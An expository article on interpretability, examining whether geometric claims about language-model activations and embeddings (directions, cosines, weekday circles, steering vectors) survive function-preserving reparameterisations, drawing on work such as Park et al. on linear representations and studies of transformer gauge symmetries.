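# Whether geometric concepts in language-model representation spaces can be given measurable meaning

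## How a language model represents text as vectors, and what geometric claims are made about them

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. To get from the text to these probabilities, it computes long lists of numbers. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a point in a space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. People who study language models describe these vectors in geometric terms, saying that a concept "is a direction", that related meanings "lie close together", or that the days of the week "form a circle".

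*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that much work on controlling and aligning models assumes that concepts correspond to stable directions, and asks, "what exactly are we moving?" According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), researchers still disagree on whether a concept inside a model is a direction, a curved surface, a hierarchy or some other object. To judge these claims, one first has to know what the vectors are and where they come from.

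### From a prompt to a probability

A language model given the prompt "Long live the" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses LLaMA-2 7B for its experiments, an open model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. If each of the three words in the prompt is one token, the model looks up three vectors in a table, called input token vectors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) analyzes a model from the same family as LLaMA-2 7B, in which each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers and 32 layers of computation follow the lookup.

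Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, so that at every position

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output},$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the running vector after layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is simply the input token vector plus everything that the layers have added so far. The list of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one position is an activation, and most of the geometric claims are about activations.

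The prediction comes from the last position, here that of "the". Attention reaches only backwards, so the activations at "Long" would be the same if the prompt went on "ago there" instead; only the last position has access to the whole prompt. After the last layer the model rescales the vector there (a step called layer normalisation), and the result is the final activation, written $\lambda(x)$ for a prompt $x$. The model also has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, which gives the token's score. The softmax function then turns all the scores into probabilities:

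$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')\big)}.$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the sum in the denominator, which runs over the whole vocabulary, makes the probabilities add up to one. If every score rose by the same amount, nothing would change, so only differences between scores matter. For two tokens,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

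The right-hand side contains the vector from "king" to "queen". The idea of a direction is best grounded here, because this vector has a definite role in the computation.

### The same arithmetic in two dimensions

Two dimensions, instead of 4,096, are enough to illustrate the definitions. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens, with the invented unembedding vectors below, and its final activation for "Long live the" is (1.5, −0.5).

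| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Probability | Score after adding (0, 1) | Probability after adding (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, −1) | 3.5 | 72.7% | 2.5 | 26.8% |
| queen | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 26.8% | 3.5 | 72.7% |
| banana | (−1, 0) | −1.5 | 0.5% | −1.5 | 0.5% |

The score of "king" is 1.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 3.5. Multiplying and adding in this way is the ordinary inner product. An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, and with it come lengths and angles: the length $\|u\|$ of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is

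$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

For "king" and "queen" this gives 3/5, an angle of about 53 degrees. A cosine of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles, or orthogonal. The formula ignores length, so two vectors can be similar by cosine without being close together. For example, (2, −1) and (4, −2) have a cosine of 1 but lie more than two units apart.

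A probe is a linear function fitted to read a property off an activation. A researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, such as sentences about men and sentences about women, and looks for weights $w$ and a threshold $b$ such that $w\cdot h+b$ is positive for one group and negative for the other. The weights (0, 1) would work in the example, where the second number of the final activation is negative and "king" is ahead of "queen". Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. Adding the vector (0, 1) to the final activation makes "king" and "queen" change places and leaves "banana" where it was, as the last two columns of the table show.

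The real model behaves rather like the toy model. Park and colleagues computed a vector from pairs of words that differ in gender, then added it at increasing strengths to LLaMA-2's final activation for "Long live the". With nothing added, the most likely next token was "king". It was "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and "queen" from 0.2 upwards. At 0.3, the five most likely tokens no longer included "king", but did include "lady", "woman" and "women".

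### Three collections of vectors called embeddings

The word "embedding" is confusing here because people use it for all three collections above. Input token vectors form a table with one entry per token, which is the same in every context. The model computes an activation for every layer at every position, and each depends on the text before it. Unembedding vectors form a second table at the output. Elhage and colleagues remark that people often call the residual stream "the embedding", and Park and colleagues use the word for the final activation. Companies also sell "embedding models", which produce a single vector for a whole passage, mostly for search.

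A table holds one vector for "bank", which covers both the river and savings senses. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, describes such a vector as partly an average over contexts. Among activations, each occurrence of "bank" has its own vector, and these vectors form a cloud. The distance from "bank" to "river" therefore depends on which collection is meant. It is a single number in the table but a distribution of numbers among activations, and that distribution differs at each layer.

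The unembedding table does not reverse the embedding table, although its name suggests it does. Elhage and colleagues show this with a model that has no layers, so the input token's vector goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which token usually follows which. For example, it can learn to predict "Obama" after "Barack", whereas an unembedding that reversed the embedding would return "Barack".

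### From word analogies to the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that distance stands for difference in meaning is older than today's models. Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, trace it through decades of work on document search and quote Hinrich Schütze's definition of a "word space", in which related words are close and unrelated words distant. The idea that directions also carry meaning became famous through Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013). In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, they trained a small network to predict words and examined its table of input vectors. They found that the vector for "King", minus the vector for "Man", plus the vector for "Woman", is very close to the vector for "Queen".

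They also measured how often this vector arithmetic gives the right word. For a question such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", they scaled the vectors to length one, computed better − good + rough, and took the word whose vector had the largest cosine with the result. Their best vectors answered 39.6% of 8,000 questions correctly, while guessing would be right a small fraction of a percent of the time. All the questions were about grammatical forms, so king and queen were not among them. On a separate test of relations in meaning, the highest rank correlation with the reference ordering was 0.275, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system. This is still much less regular than the king and queen example suggests.

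Later results depended heavily on the test questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on a larger and more varied one.

This work led to a more general claim, the linear representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues date the hypothesis's popularity to a 2022 paper on small networks by Nelson Elhage and others, and counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. There is also a theoretical argument that training should produce such directions. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) prove that, in a simplified model of language built from yes-or-no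 concepts, next-token training pushes the vector differences between the words in matched pairs towards being parallel.

It is less clear what the hypothesis rules out. The strong version holds that all features are directions, and Lee and colleagues list counterexamples. The weak version holds that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that this version can survive any counterexample, because a defender can reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They propose specifying the model, the location within it, the feature and the texts before making the claim.

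### Four claims and what it takes to check them

The complaint applies to geometric talk in general. A metaphor may offer a useful picture, but no particular result would show it to be wrong. A measurable quantity comes with a stated procedure that someone else could carry out and that could have given a different result. A formula alone is not enough. The cosine formula returns a number for any two vectors, including those for "dodecahedron" and "chilly", but Karlgren and Kanerva think a system should give no answer for that pair. The same sentence can often be either a metaphor or a measurement, depending on whether the speaker is prepared to supply a measurement procedure.

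To test the claim that "gender is a direction in this model", a reader needs to know which set of vectors and which layer it refers to, which words or texts represent the concept, and whether the direction is meant for reading the concept, changing it, or only describing word pairs. The reader also needs a baseline for comparison. Park and colleagues supplied all of this for unembedding vectors. For each of 27 concepts, they averaged the differences between matched words, leaving out one pair at a time, and checked whether the omitted pair's difference aligned with that average more closely than the differences between 100,000 random pairs did. It did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, and that exception is good evidence that a concept could fail the test.

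The choice of feature alone can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Probes for "black" and "white" discs were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Someone who had tried only the first pair would have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. Even a perfect probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads, so a claim about use needs an intervention such as steering.

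The vectors for two concepts can be nearly orthogonal by chance. Karlgren and Kanerva explain that in two dimensions the angle between random directions is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 180 degrees, but the angles concentrate around 90 as dimensions are added. In 1,000 dimensions, about 95% of them fall within four degrees of a right angle. An angle of 88 degrees between "French" and "female" is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the angles between unrelated concepts in the same model. That comparison has to use the model's own vectors, because they are not spread evenly in all directions. A claim of orthogonality must also specify which inner product defines the angle, since training does not single one out.

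People who say that two texts are close usually don't specify what the closeness is supposed to track. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested embeddings on physical measurements of mass, distance, time and volume, which have right answers. For example, a thousand metres is one kilometre, and two kilometres is no further from one kilometre than from three. Distances between text embeddings followed the physical quantities only weakly. They depended strongly on how alike the strings of characters looked, and recalibrating the similarities did not help much. Without a check for this problem, a claim that two texts are close may only describe their spelling. Plisiecki proposes a check that works for any kind of text: compare the similarity of passages that mean the same thing in different words with that of passages that look alike but mean different things.

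The claim that weekdays form a circle goes back to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which found the seven days arranged in calendar order in the activations of two models. Seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring starting point and direction, so the calendar order is unlikely to appear by chance. But the circle is visible only in a two-dimensional projection of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the choice of projection matters because some linear map to the plane can generally put seven points in any arrangement. Engels and colleagues used axes along which the data vary widely, a rule that does not depend on the calendar. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) later found that activations from ordinary text cluster at the seven days and leave the arcs between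 them empty.

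## When a geometric statement describes the model and not its coordinates

Engels and colleagues looked for the weekday circle along the axes on which activations vary most. How much activations vary along an axis depends on the axis's units, and a model's behaviour does not determine all of these units. A researcher can reparameterise a model, changing its internal numbers in a coordinated way that keeps the probability of every next token exactly the same. A quantity that stays the same under reparameterisation is invariant. An angle that changes describes one way of writing the model down, much as "twice as hot as yesterday" can be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit.

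### Two models with identical outputs

The activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. If the model's next step multiplies them by the readout weights (2, 3), their scores are 2 and 5. Stretching the second axis tenfold changes the activations to (1, 0) and (1, 10), and dividing the second weight by ten compensates for the stretch. The new weights (2, 0.3) give the same scores, 2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 2 and 2 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 5, but the cosine drops to 0.10, an angle of 84 degrees. Anyone comparing the two activations by cosine would call them fairly similar in the first model and nearly unrelated in the second, although no experiment on the outputs could tell the models apart.

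The stretch is only one example. Any matrix $D$ that has an inverse will do, because

$$h' = Dh, \qquad W' = WD^{-1}, \qquad W'h' = WD^{-1}Dh = Wh.$$

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) explains that applying an invertible map to a language model's final activation leaves all next-token probabilities unchanged if the unembedding absorbs the inverse. Whitening, for example, can make the final activations spread equally in every direction without changing any predictions. Many papers call this freedom a "gauge", a term from physics.

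Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector also leaves a model's output probabilities unchanged, but it can change the cosines between those vectors. For example, the unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. Adding (10, 10) to every unembedding vector turns these two into (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 220/221, or about 0.995. For a final activation $\lambda$, the shift adds the same amount, $\lambda\cdot(10,10)$, to every token's score, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this shift among the standard symmetries of neural networks. A large enough shift can bring the cosine between any two tokens' unembedding vectors as close to 1 as one likes, so a table of such cosines is poor evidence about how the model relates the tokens.

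The difference between the two vectors is (1, −1) both before and after the shift. Park and colleagues measured differences between matched words, so the shift does not affect their results. A stretch would affect them, because it also changes the angles between differences. Their causal inner product is an attempt to address this problem.

### Affine maps, similarities and isometries

A geometric statement that is false after one change of coordinates may still be true after many others, so Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, want every geometric claim to come with the set of changes under which it holds. They use three sets, each contained in the one before. An affine map is $h \mapsto Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a shift. It is a similarity if $A = sQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection and $s$ is a positive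 number, which means it multiplies all distances by $s$. A similarity with $s = 1$ is an isometry.

| Maps | What they can do | What they preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Affine maps | Stretch axes by different amounts, shear, rotate, reflect, shift | Rank and span of the centred activations; whether one subspace lies inside another |
| Similarities | Rotate, reflect, shift, enlarge everything by one factor | All of the above, and angles between directions, nearest neighbours, the leading principal components, intrinsic dimension estimated from neighbour distances |
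| Isometries | Rotate, reflect, shift | All of the above, and norms (lengths), distances and the size of a steering vector |

The span of a set of vectors is everything you can build by adding multiples of them together, and the rank is the number of dimensions in the span. Activations are centred when their average has been subtracted. An affine map moves the span, but the same vectors, once mapped, still span it, and the rank stays the same.

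A smooth curve remains one-dimensional however one stretches the space around it. But researchers have to estimate intrinsic dimension from a finite sample of activations, commonly using the ratios of distances between neighbouring points, and an uneven stretch changes those ratios. Similarly, an affine map turns the weekday circle into an ellipse but keeps the days in calendar order, so the order is a more robust finding than the roundness. However, a strong enough stretch would change which axes have the most variance, so the procedure that found the order could produce a different plane.

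The angles in the table are between directions, such as the difference between one point and another, and a shift preserves them because it is an isometry. The cosine of two activations or two unembedding vectors is instead the cosine of an angle measured at the origin, which can change because a shift moves the points but not the origin. This is why the shift in the second worked example took a cosine from 0 to 0.995. Yao and colleagues point out that subtracting the average first can remove this dependence on the origin.

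In Yao and colleagues' framework, a complete claim specifies the allowed maps, the kind of object that represents the concept, the procedure that produces the object, and the property the object is claimed to have. When an allowed map is applied to the activations, the procedure must return the correspondingly mapped object, and the property must still hold. Yao and colleagues use a well-known study of refusal by Andy Arditi and others to illustrate what goes wrong when a claim doesn't meet this standard. Arditi's team computed one vector, the difference between two average activations. In one experiment they added the vector to activations, and in another they removed its direction from them. The vector's length affects only the first intervention. Both interventions worked, and Arditi's team reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results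 but object that the experiments concern different kinds of object.

An analysis with several steps is usually only as general as its least general step. A researcher might estimate a direction by subtracting averages, which is compatible with every affine map, then compare it with another direction by cosine, which only similarities preserve, and finally choose a steering strength in absolute units, which only isometries preserve. Unless there is an argument to the contrary, the conclusion holds only up to isometry. Where the architecture allows more maps, Yao and colleagues rule out restricting them to isometries to keep every quantity in the table, because a quantity that differs between two versions of the same function cannot be a property of the function.

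### How much a stretch changes in trained networks

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured how much a change of coordinates alters cosine similarity in two image-recognition networks. One was a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits (the Digits dataset), and the other was a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where it reached 68% accuracy. Cain applied an invertible matrix to each network's last hidden vectors and its inverse to the classifier that takes them as input. All predictions stayed the same, as the algebra guarantees, and rounding changed the scores by at most around 0.00001. The cosine between pairs of hidden vectors changed by an average of 0.133 for Digits and 0.050 for CIFAR-10.

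For each input, Cain also listed the ten other inputs with the highest cosine similarity to it, before and after the change. The number of inputs on both lists, divided by the number on at least one of them, averaged 0.72 in both experiments. Two lists of ten with a ratio of 0.72 share between eight and nine members, so about 16% of each list is new. Cain's estimate that roughly 28% of nearest neighbours changed is therefore somewhat too high.

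These numbers depend on the strength of the distortion. Cain varied it on CIFAR-10, measuring strength as the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. At a ratio of 1, where the map is a rotation, cosines did not change. At 20, they changed by 0.08 on average, and 37% of inputs had a new nearest neighbour. No ratio is the correct one, so the results show only that cosines and neighbours can change a good deal while the function stays the same.

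These are also small networks that do not process language, and Cain inserted the map just before a linear classifier, where it is easiest to undo. Further inside a network, a nonlinear step usually comes between the map and any later matrix that could undo it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* which linear maps a later matrix can still undo after various nonlinear steps. For ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, these are only reorderings of the coordinates combined with positive rescalings. Rotations mix positive and negative numbers, so once ReLU has set the negative ones to zero, no later matrix can undo the rotation for every input.

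Godfrey and colleagues tested this by altering one layer of a trained image network, freezing the network up to that point, and retraining the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a permitted reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. Which coordinate changes are possible therefore has to be worked out separately for each place in a network, and it would be wrong to conclude from Cain's experiments that every layer of every network allows any invertible map.

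### What a transformer allows at queries, keys and values

Attention gives the most freedom to change a transformer's coordinates without changing the model. At every position, each attention head multiplies the normalised activation by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key, both with far fewer dimensions than the activation. How much one position draws on another depends on the product $q \cdot k$ of the first position's query with the second's key. If all of a head's queries are multiplied by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and all its keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ (the inverse of $\Lambda$, transposed), every such product stays the same. Since an invertible map can take two non-parallel keys to any other two non-parallel vectors, the angle between them can be set to anything strictly between 0° and 180° without changing these products.

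Values, the vectors that carry information from one position to another, behave in the same way, because each head multiplies them by an output matrix that can absorb the inverse of any change. In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, standard attention heads have only these freedoms and the freedom to reorder the heads. They count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. When they applied permitted changes to GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the outputs agreed to machine precision, while other changes produced large errors.

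Many current models, including LLaMA and Qwen, use rotary position encoding, which restricts how queries and keys can be transformed without changing their products. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the position in the text. A map preserves the products only if it commutes with all of these rotations. Yao and colleagues show that, in the usual case where each pair rotates at its own speed, such a map can only rotate and rescale within each pair. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128.

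Cosines between keys still depend on the choice of coordinates, because each pair of coordinates can have its own scale. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.5. Multiplying the first pair of coordinates by ten in all keys and dividing it by ten in all queries leaves the model's attention unchanged, but the keys become (10, 0, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.99.

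This has a practical consequence for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity to one another. Yao and colleagues observe that KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. They don't dispute that the method performs well. Their complaint is about explaining its performance by the geometry of the keys, and they suggest a distance that would not have the problem:

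$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(q\cdot k_1 - q\cdot k_2)^2\big].$$

The average is over the queries that actually occur, so $d^2$ is the mean squared change in $q \cdot k$ when one key replaces the other. A permitted map does not change any of these products, so it does not change $d$ either. This distance uses the model's own queries to compare its keys, and metrics based on the model's output apply the same idea to the whole network.

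Multiplying an attention head's query weights by a number $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ leaves the model's outputs unchanged. But *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that this divides the gradient of the query weights by $c$ and multiplies the gradient of the key weights by $c$. Ranking heads by gradient size, as a measure of importance, may therefore give different results for the same function.

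### Why the residual stream allows little more than rotations

The residual stream has less freedom in its choice of coordinates than queries and keys do, because the model normalises the activation before each part of the transformer reads it. Without this step, the standard argument described in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) would apply: every part reads from and writes to the stream through matrices, so one can apply any invertible map to the stream, build its inverse into every matrix that reads from it, and leave the function unchanged. Most current open models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root-mean-square size and so, up to a constant, by its length.

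The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) from the first worked example show why normalisation matters. Dividing them by their lengths gives (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Stretching the second axis tenfold before normalising gives (1, 0) and (0.10, 1.00) instead. Undoing the stretch then gives (1, 0), which is correct, and (0.10, 0.10), which is about a seventh of the correct length. The error differs from one activation to the next, so no fixed matrix can correct it.

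A rotation does not change lengths, so it does not affect the rescaling in RMSNorm. A theorem in *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states that one can rotate the whole residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm without changing the output, provided the input table, the weights and the unembedding are adjusted to match. Ashkboos and colleagues used this exact rotation to align activations with their principal components, then deleted the smallest components as an approximation. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of tasks.

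Every layer of an ordinary transformer adds to the same running vector, so a rotation of the coordinates must be the same at all layers. The angle between a vector from layer 5 and one from layer 20 is therefore invariant too, but this does not show that the two vectors have the same role. Lengths are not invariant. RMSNorm divides out any common factor, so doubling the input vectors and everything the layers write leaves the outputs unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. Calling a steering vector "of length 5" therefore has no fixed meaning across these rescaled versions of a model, but calling it a tenth as long as the typical activation does.

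RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Rotations generally do not commute with unequal gains. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay where they are, the only rotations and reflections that still leave the model's function unchanged are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Using the others requires first moving the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, as *QuaRot* (2024), another compression method, does. Moving the gains is also a reparameterisation, so a claim about the function must still hold under all rotations.

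Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates before rescaling. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which a rotation has to preserve. Adding the same number to every coordinate also has no effect on the output, but it changes the raw cosines between activations. Raw cosines are therefore not invariant in these models, though cosines taken after subtracting each activation's mean are.

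The final activation is less constrained than the residual stream it comes from. The gains of the last normalisation act just before the unembedding, so one can multiply a gain by ten and divide the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector by ten without changing the model's output. This is the stretch from the first worked example, applied to a real architecture. It does not work in models that use the same table for input embeddings and unembedding, unless the rest of the model can compensate.

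| Place | Changes that alter no output | Are cosines invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | Any invertible map | No |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | A separate rotation and rescaling of each coordinate pair | No |
| Values | Any invertible map | No |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | One rotation or reflection, and one rescaling, for the whole stream | Yes |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Rotations that respect (1, 1, …, 1), one rescaling, adding one number to all coordinates | Yes, after subtracting each activation's mean |
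| Final activation, separate unembedding table | Rescaling of each coordinate, among others | No |
| Unembedding vectors, separate table | The matching rescalings, and a common shift | No |

Rotation alone can change the results of some measurements. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a statistical method for deciding how many principal components of a set of activations to keep. The method shuffles the values within each coordinate, which breaks up the correlations between coordinates, and keeps the components that are larger than those of the shuffled data. A rotation doesn't change the size of the real components, but it does change which values are in the same coordinate. This changes the shuffled data, so the method can keep a different number of components.

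In a test that isolated this effect, rotation changed the number of components for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. Karasan then used the count as part of a score for deciding whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Across five language models, rotation changed a median of 26% of decisions, whereas rerunning the shuffles with another random seed changed none of 1,200. Scores that do not depend on the choice of coordinates stayed the same, and they separated passages with the evidence from those without it about as well as the coordinate-dependent score did. Karasan found no clear benefit from the coordinate-dependent measure for this task. These results are better evidence about language models than Cain's because the architecture allows the maps that Karasan tested.

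### Whether the coordinates of a trained model are facts

An obvious objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and people study and use that one. Its coordinates are as much a fact about it as its outputs are, so it seems odd to disregard them because a different set of weights could have produced the same outputs.

Yao and colleagues accept that such facts are real, but reply that a quantity that varies among equivalent versions of a model describes the weights and the training that produced them, not the function. Anyone who wants to attribute it to something more general than one training run must show that it recurs across random seeds and runs. This distinction is reasonable, and much of the objector's work is compatible with it. For example, a steering vector that works in one model still works there if the coordinates are relabelled. When Sweeney reordered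 the coordinates, flipped their signs, and transformed the steering vectors to match, the vectors' effects stayed the same to within 0.0001, even though the lists of the ten largest coordinates before and after had no entries in common. An invariant claim can therefore describe the vector's effect but cannot refer to "coordinate 17".

The coordinates of trained models have a special status. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the coordinates had no special status, each feature should be spread thinly over many of them. The researchers measured how common extreme values were using kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. It was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates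 and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

The model does not need this arrangement, however. Elhage and colleagues rotated a whole model, using a variant with normalisation compatible with rotation, and its loss changed by less than it varies between training runs with different seeds. They also trained models in which a fixed random rotation separated the residual stream from the layers that read it. These learned as well as the ordinary model, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for every weight and so treats the existing axes differently from other directions. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains how this differs from plain gradient descent. If a network's weights are rotated before training and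 rotated back afterwards, gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one.

Extreme coordinates matter to engineers who want to store activations in four bits, and *QuaRot* uses rotations to remove them. They also undermine, or at least limit, Yao and colleagues' reply. Elhage and colleagues were following up on a report of the same phenomenon in other large transformers, so it recurs across models. That rules out an accident of a single training run, but an effect of the training algorithm would recur just as reliably, and the rotated models show that a model can compute the same function without extreme coordinates.

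It is hard to check whether a geometric structure recurs across training runs, because two runs may learn similar functions in different coordinates. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) searched for reorderings and rotations that would align separately trained GPT-2 models. After aligning two models, they could average the weights in any proportion with little or no loss of performance, which is often not possible with reorderings alone. Comparing the original coordinates directly would have made these models look far more different than they are. Researchers comparing geometry across models therefore have to either align the models first or use quantities that need no alignment.

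## Directions: reading a concept and changing it

The claim that gender is a direction in a language model could mean several things. One is that the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". Another is that a linear probe can predict from an activation whether the next word will be male or female. A third is that adding a certain vector to an activation makes female words more likely without also changing, say, the language. Park and colleagues found all three meanings in earlier research and worked out how they are related for a model's final activation. The best vector for reading a concept is often a poor choice for changing it.

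### From word pairs to a probe

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ in nothing else. For male→female, these include "king" and "queen", and "man" and "woman". In its exact form, the claim that the pairs share a direction is that for every pair $(y_0, y_1)$

$$\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0)=\alpha\,\bar\gamma_W,\qquad \alpha>0,$$

where $\bar\gamma_W$ is one fixed vector for the concept $W$ and $\alpha$ is a number that may differ between pairs. It has to be positive because the opposite arrow leads from female to male.

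Putting this into the formula for the log-odds of two tokens gives a probe in one step:

$$\log\frac{P(y_1\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)}=\alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma_W.$$

The direction computed from word pairs is therefore a linear probe that doesn't need to be fitted to labelled texts. But it only predicts which word of a pair is more likely, and both may be very unlikely.

A fitted probe can give a different direction because it can use features that only correlate with the concept. In an example from Park and colleagues, French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe fitted to detect gender in such texts could use signs of French as evidence, and its weights would then partly measure language. Pairs such as "king" and "queen" hold the language fixed, so the direction they share does not pick up the correlation.

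### From prompts to a displacement

To find a vector that changes a concept, Park and colleagues compare prompts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," instead of words. The second prompt has to make female words more likely than the first does, without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender. Language is such a concept, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of language and gender. If the final activations of all such prompt pairs differ in the same direction, that direction is $\bar\lambda_W$.

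These conditions say a good deal about how $\bar\lambda_W$ relates to the word-pair directions. For gender $W$ and any concept $Z$ that can vary freely of it,

$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W>0,\qquad \bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z=0.$$

Adding $c\,\bar\lambda_W$ to a final activation changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" to $\alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_W + c\,\alpha\,\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W$, which rises with $c$. The log-odds of "roi" against "king" become $\alpha'\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_Z + c\,\alpha'\,\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z$, where $\alpha'$ is the factor for this pair. The last term is zero, so these log-odds do not change. This is the theorem that links differences between prompts to intervention.

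The theorem concerns only the odds within such pairs, so the total probability of all words for people, for example, could still change. It also depends on the softmax formula, which applies only to the final activation. Lee and colleagues object to using such results to justify claims about earlier layers, where researchers usually steer. They also point out that many features have no matched pairs. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is hard to name a word that differs from "Golden Gate Bridge" in that respect alone.

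### The three senses in LLaMA-2 7B

To test for the shared difference, Park and colleagues compared matched word pairs with random ones. They tested 27 concepts: 22 from a set of analogy questions, four pairs of languages, and the contrast between common and uncommon synonyms. Only thing→part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats", failed.

Thing→part had 13 pairs, and seven concepts with fewer pairs passed, so a shortage of examples does not explain the exception. One of the seven, pronoun→possessive, had only four pairs. With one left out for testing, each of its directions was an average of three differences, which is little evidence. Tokenization also adds noise. LLaMA-2's vocabulary splits "princess" into two tokens, so the word has no unembedding vector of its own, and the token for the French word "bas" is also the beginning of "basalt" and "basin". Beating random pairs shows only that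 a concept's differences have something in common, which is much weaker than being exactly parallel, as the definition requires.

Park and colleagues tested the other two senses on fewer concepts in their main experiments. The direction from French to Spanish words separated the final activations of 218 French Wikipedia passages from those of 214 Spanish ones, while the male→female direction gave no information about the language. Because prompts that differ in only one concept are hard to find, they computed the displacements from the word pairs, using their causal inner product. In prompts that "king" should follow, such as "Arthur was a legendary", adding the male→female displacement raised the log-odds of "queen" relative to "king" but not those of "King" relative to "king".

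### Why a probe is not a displacement

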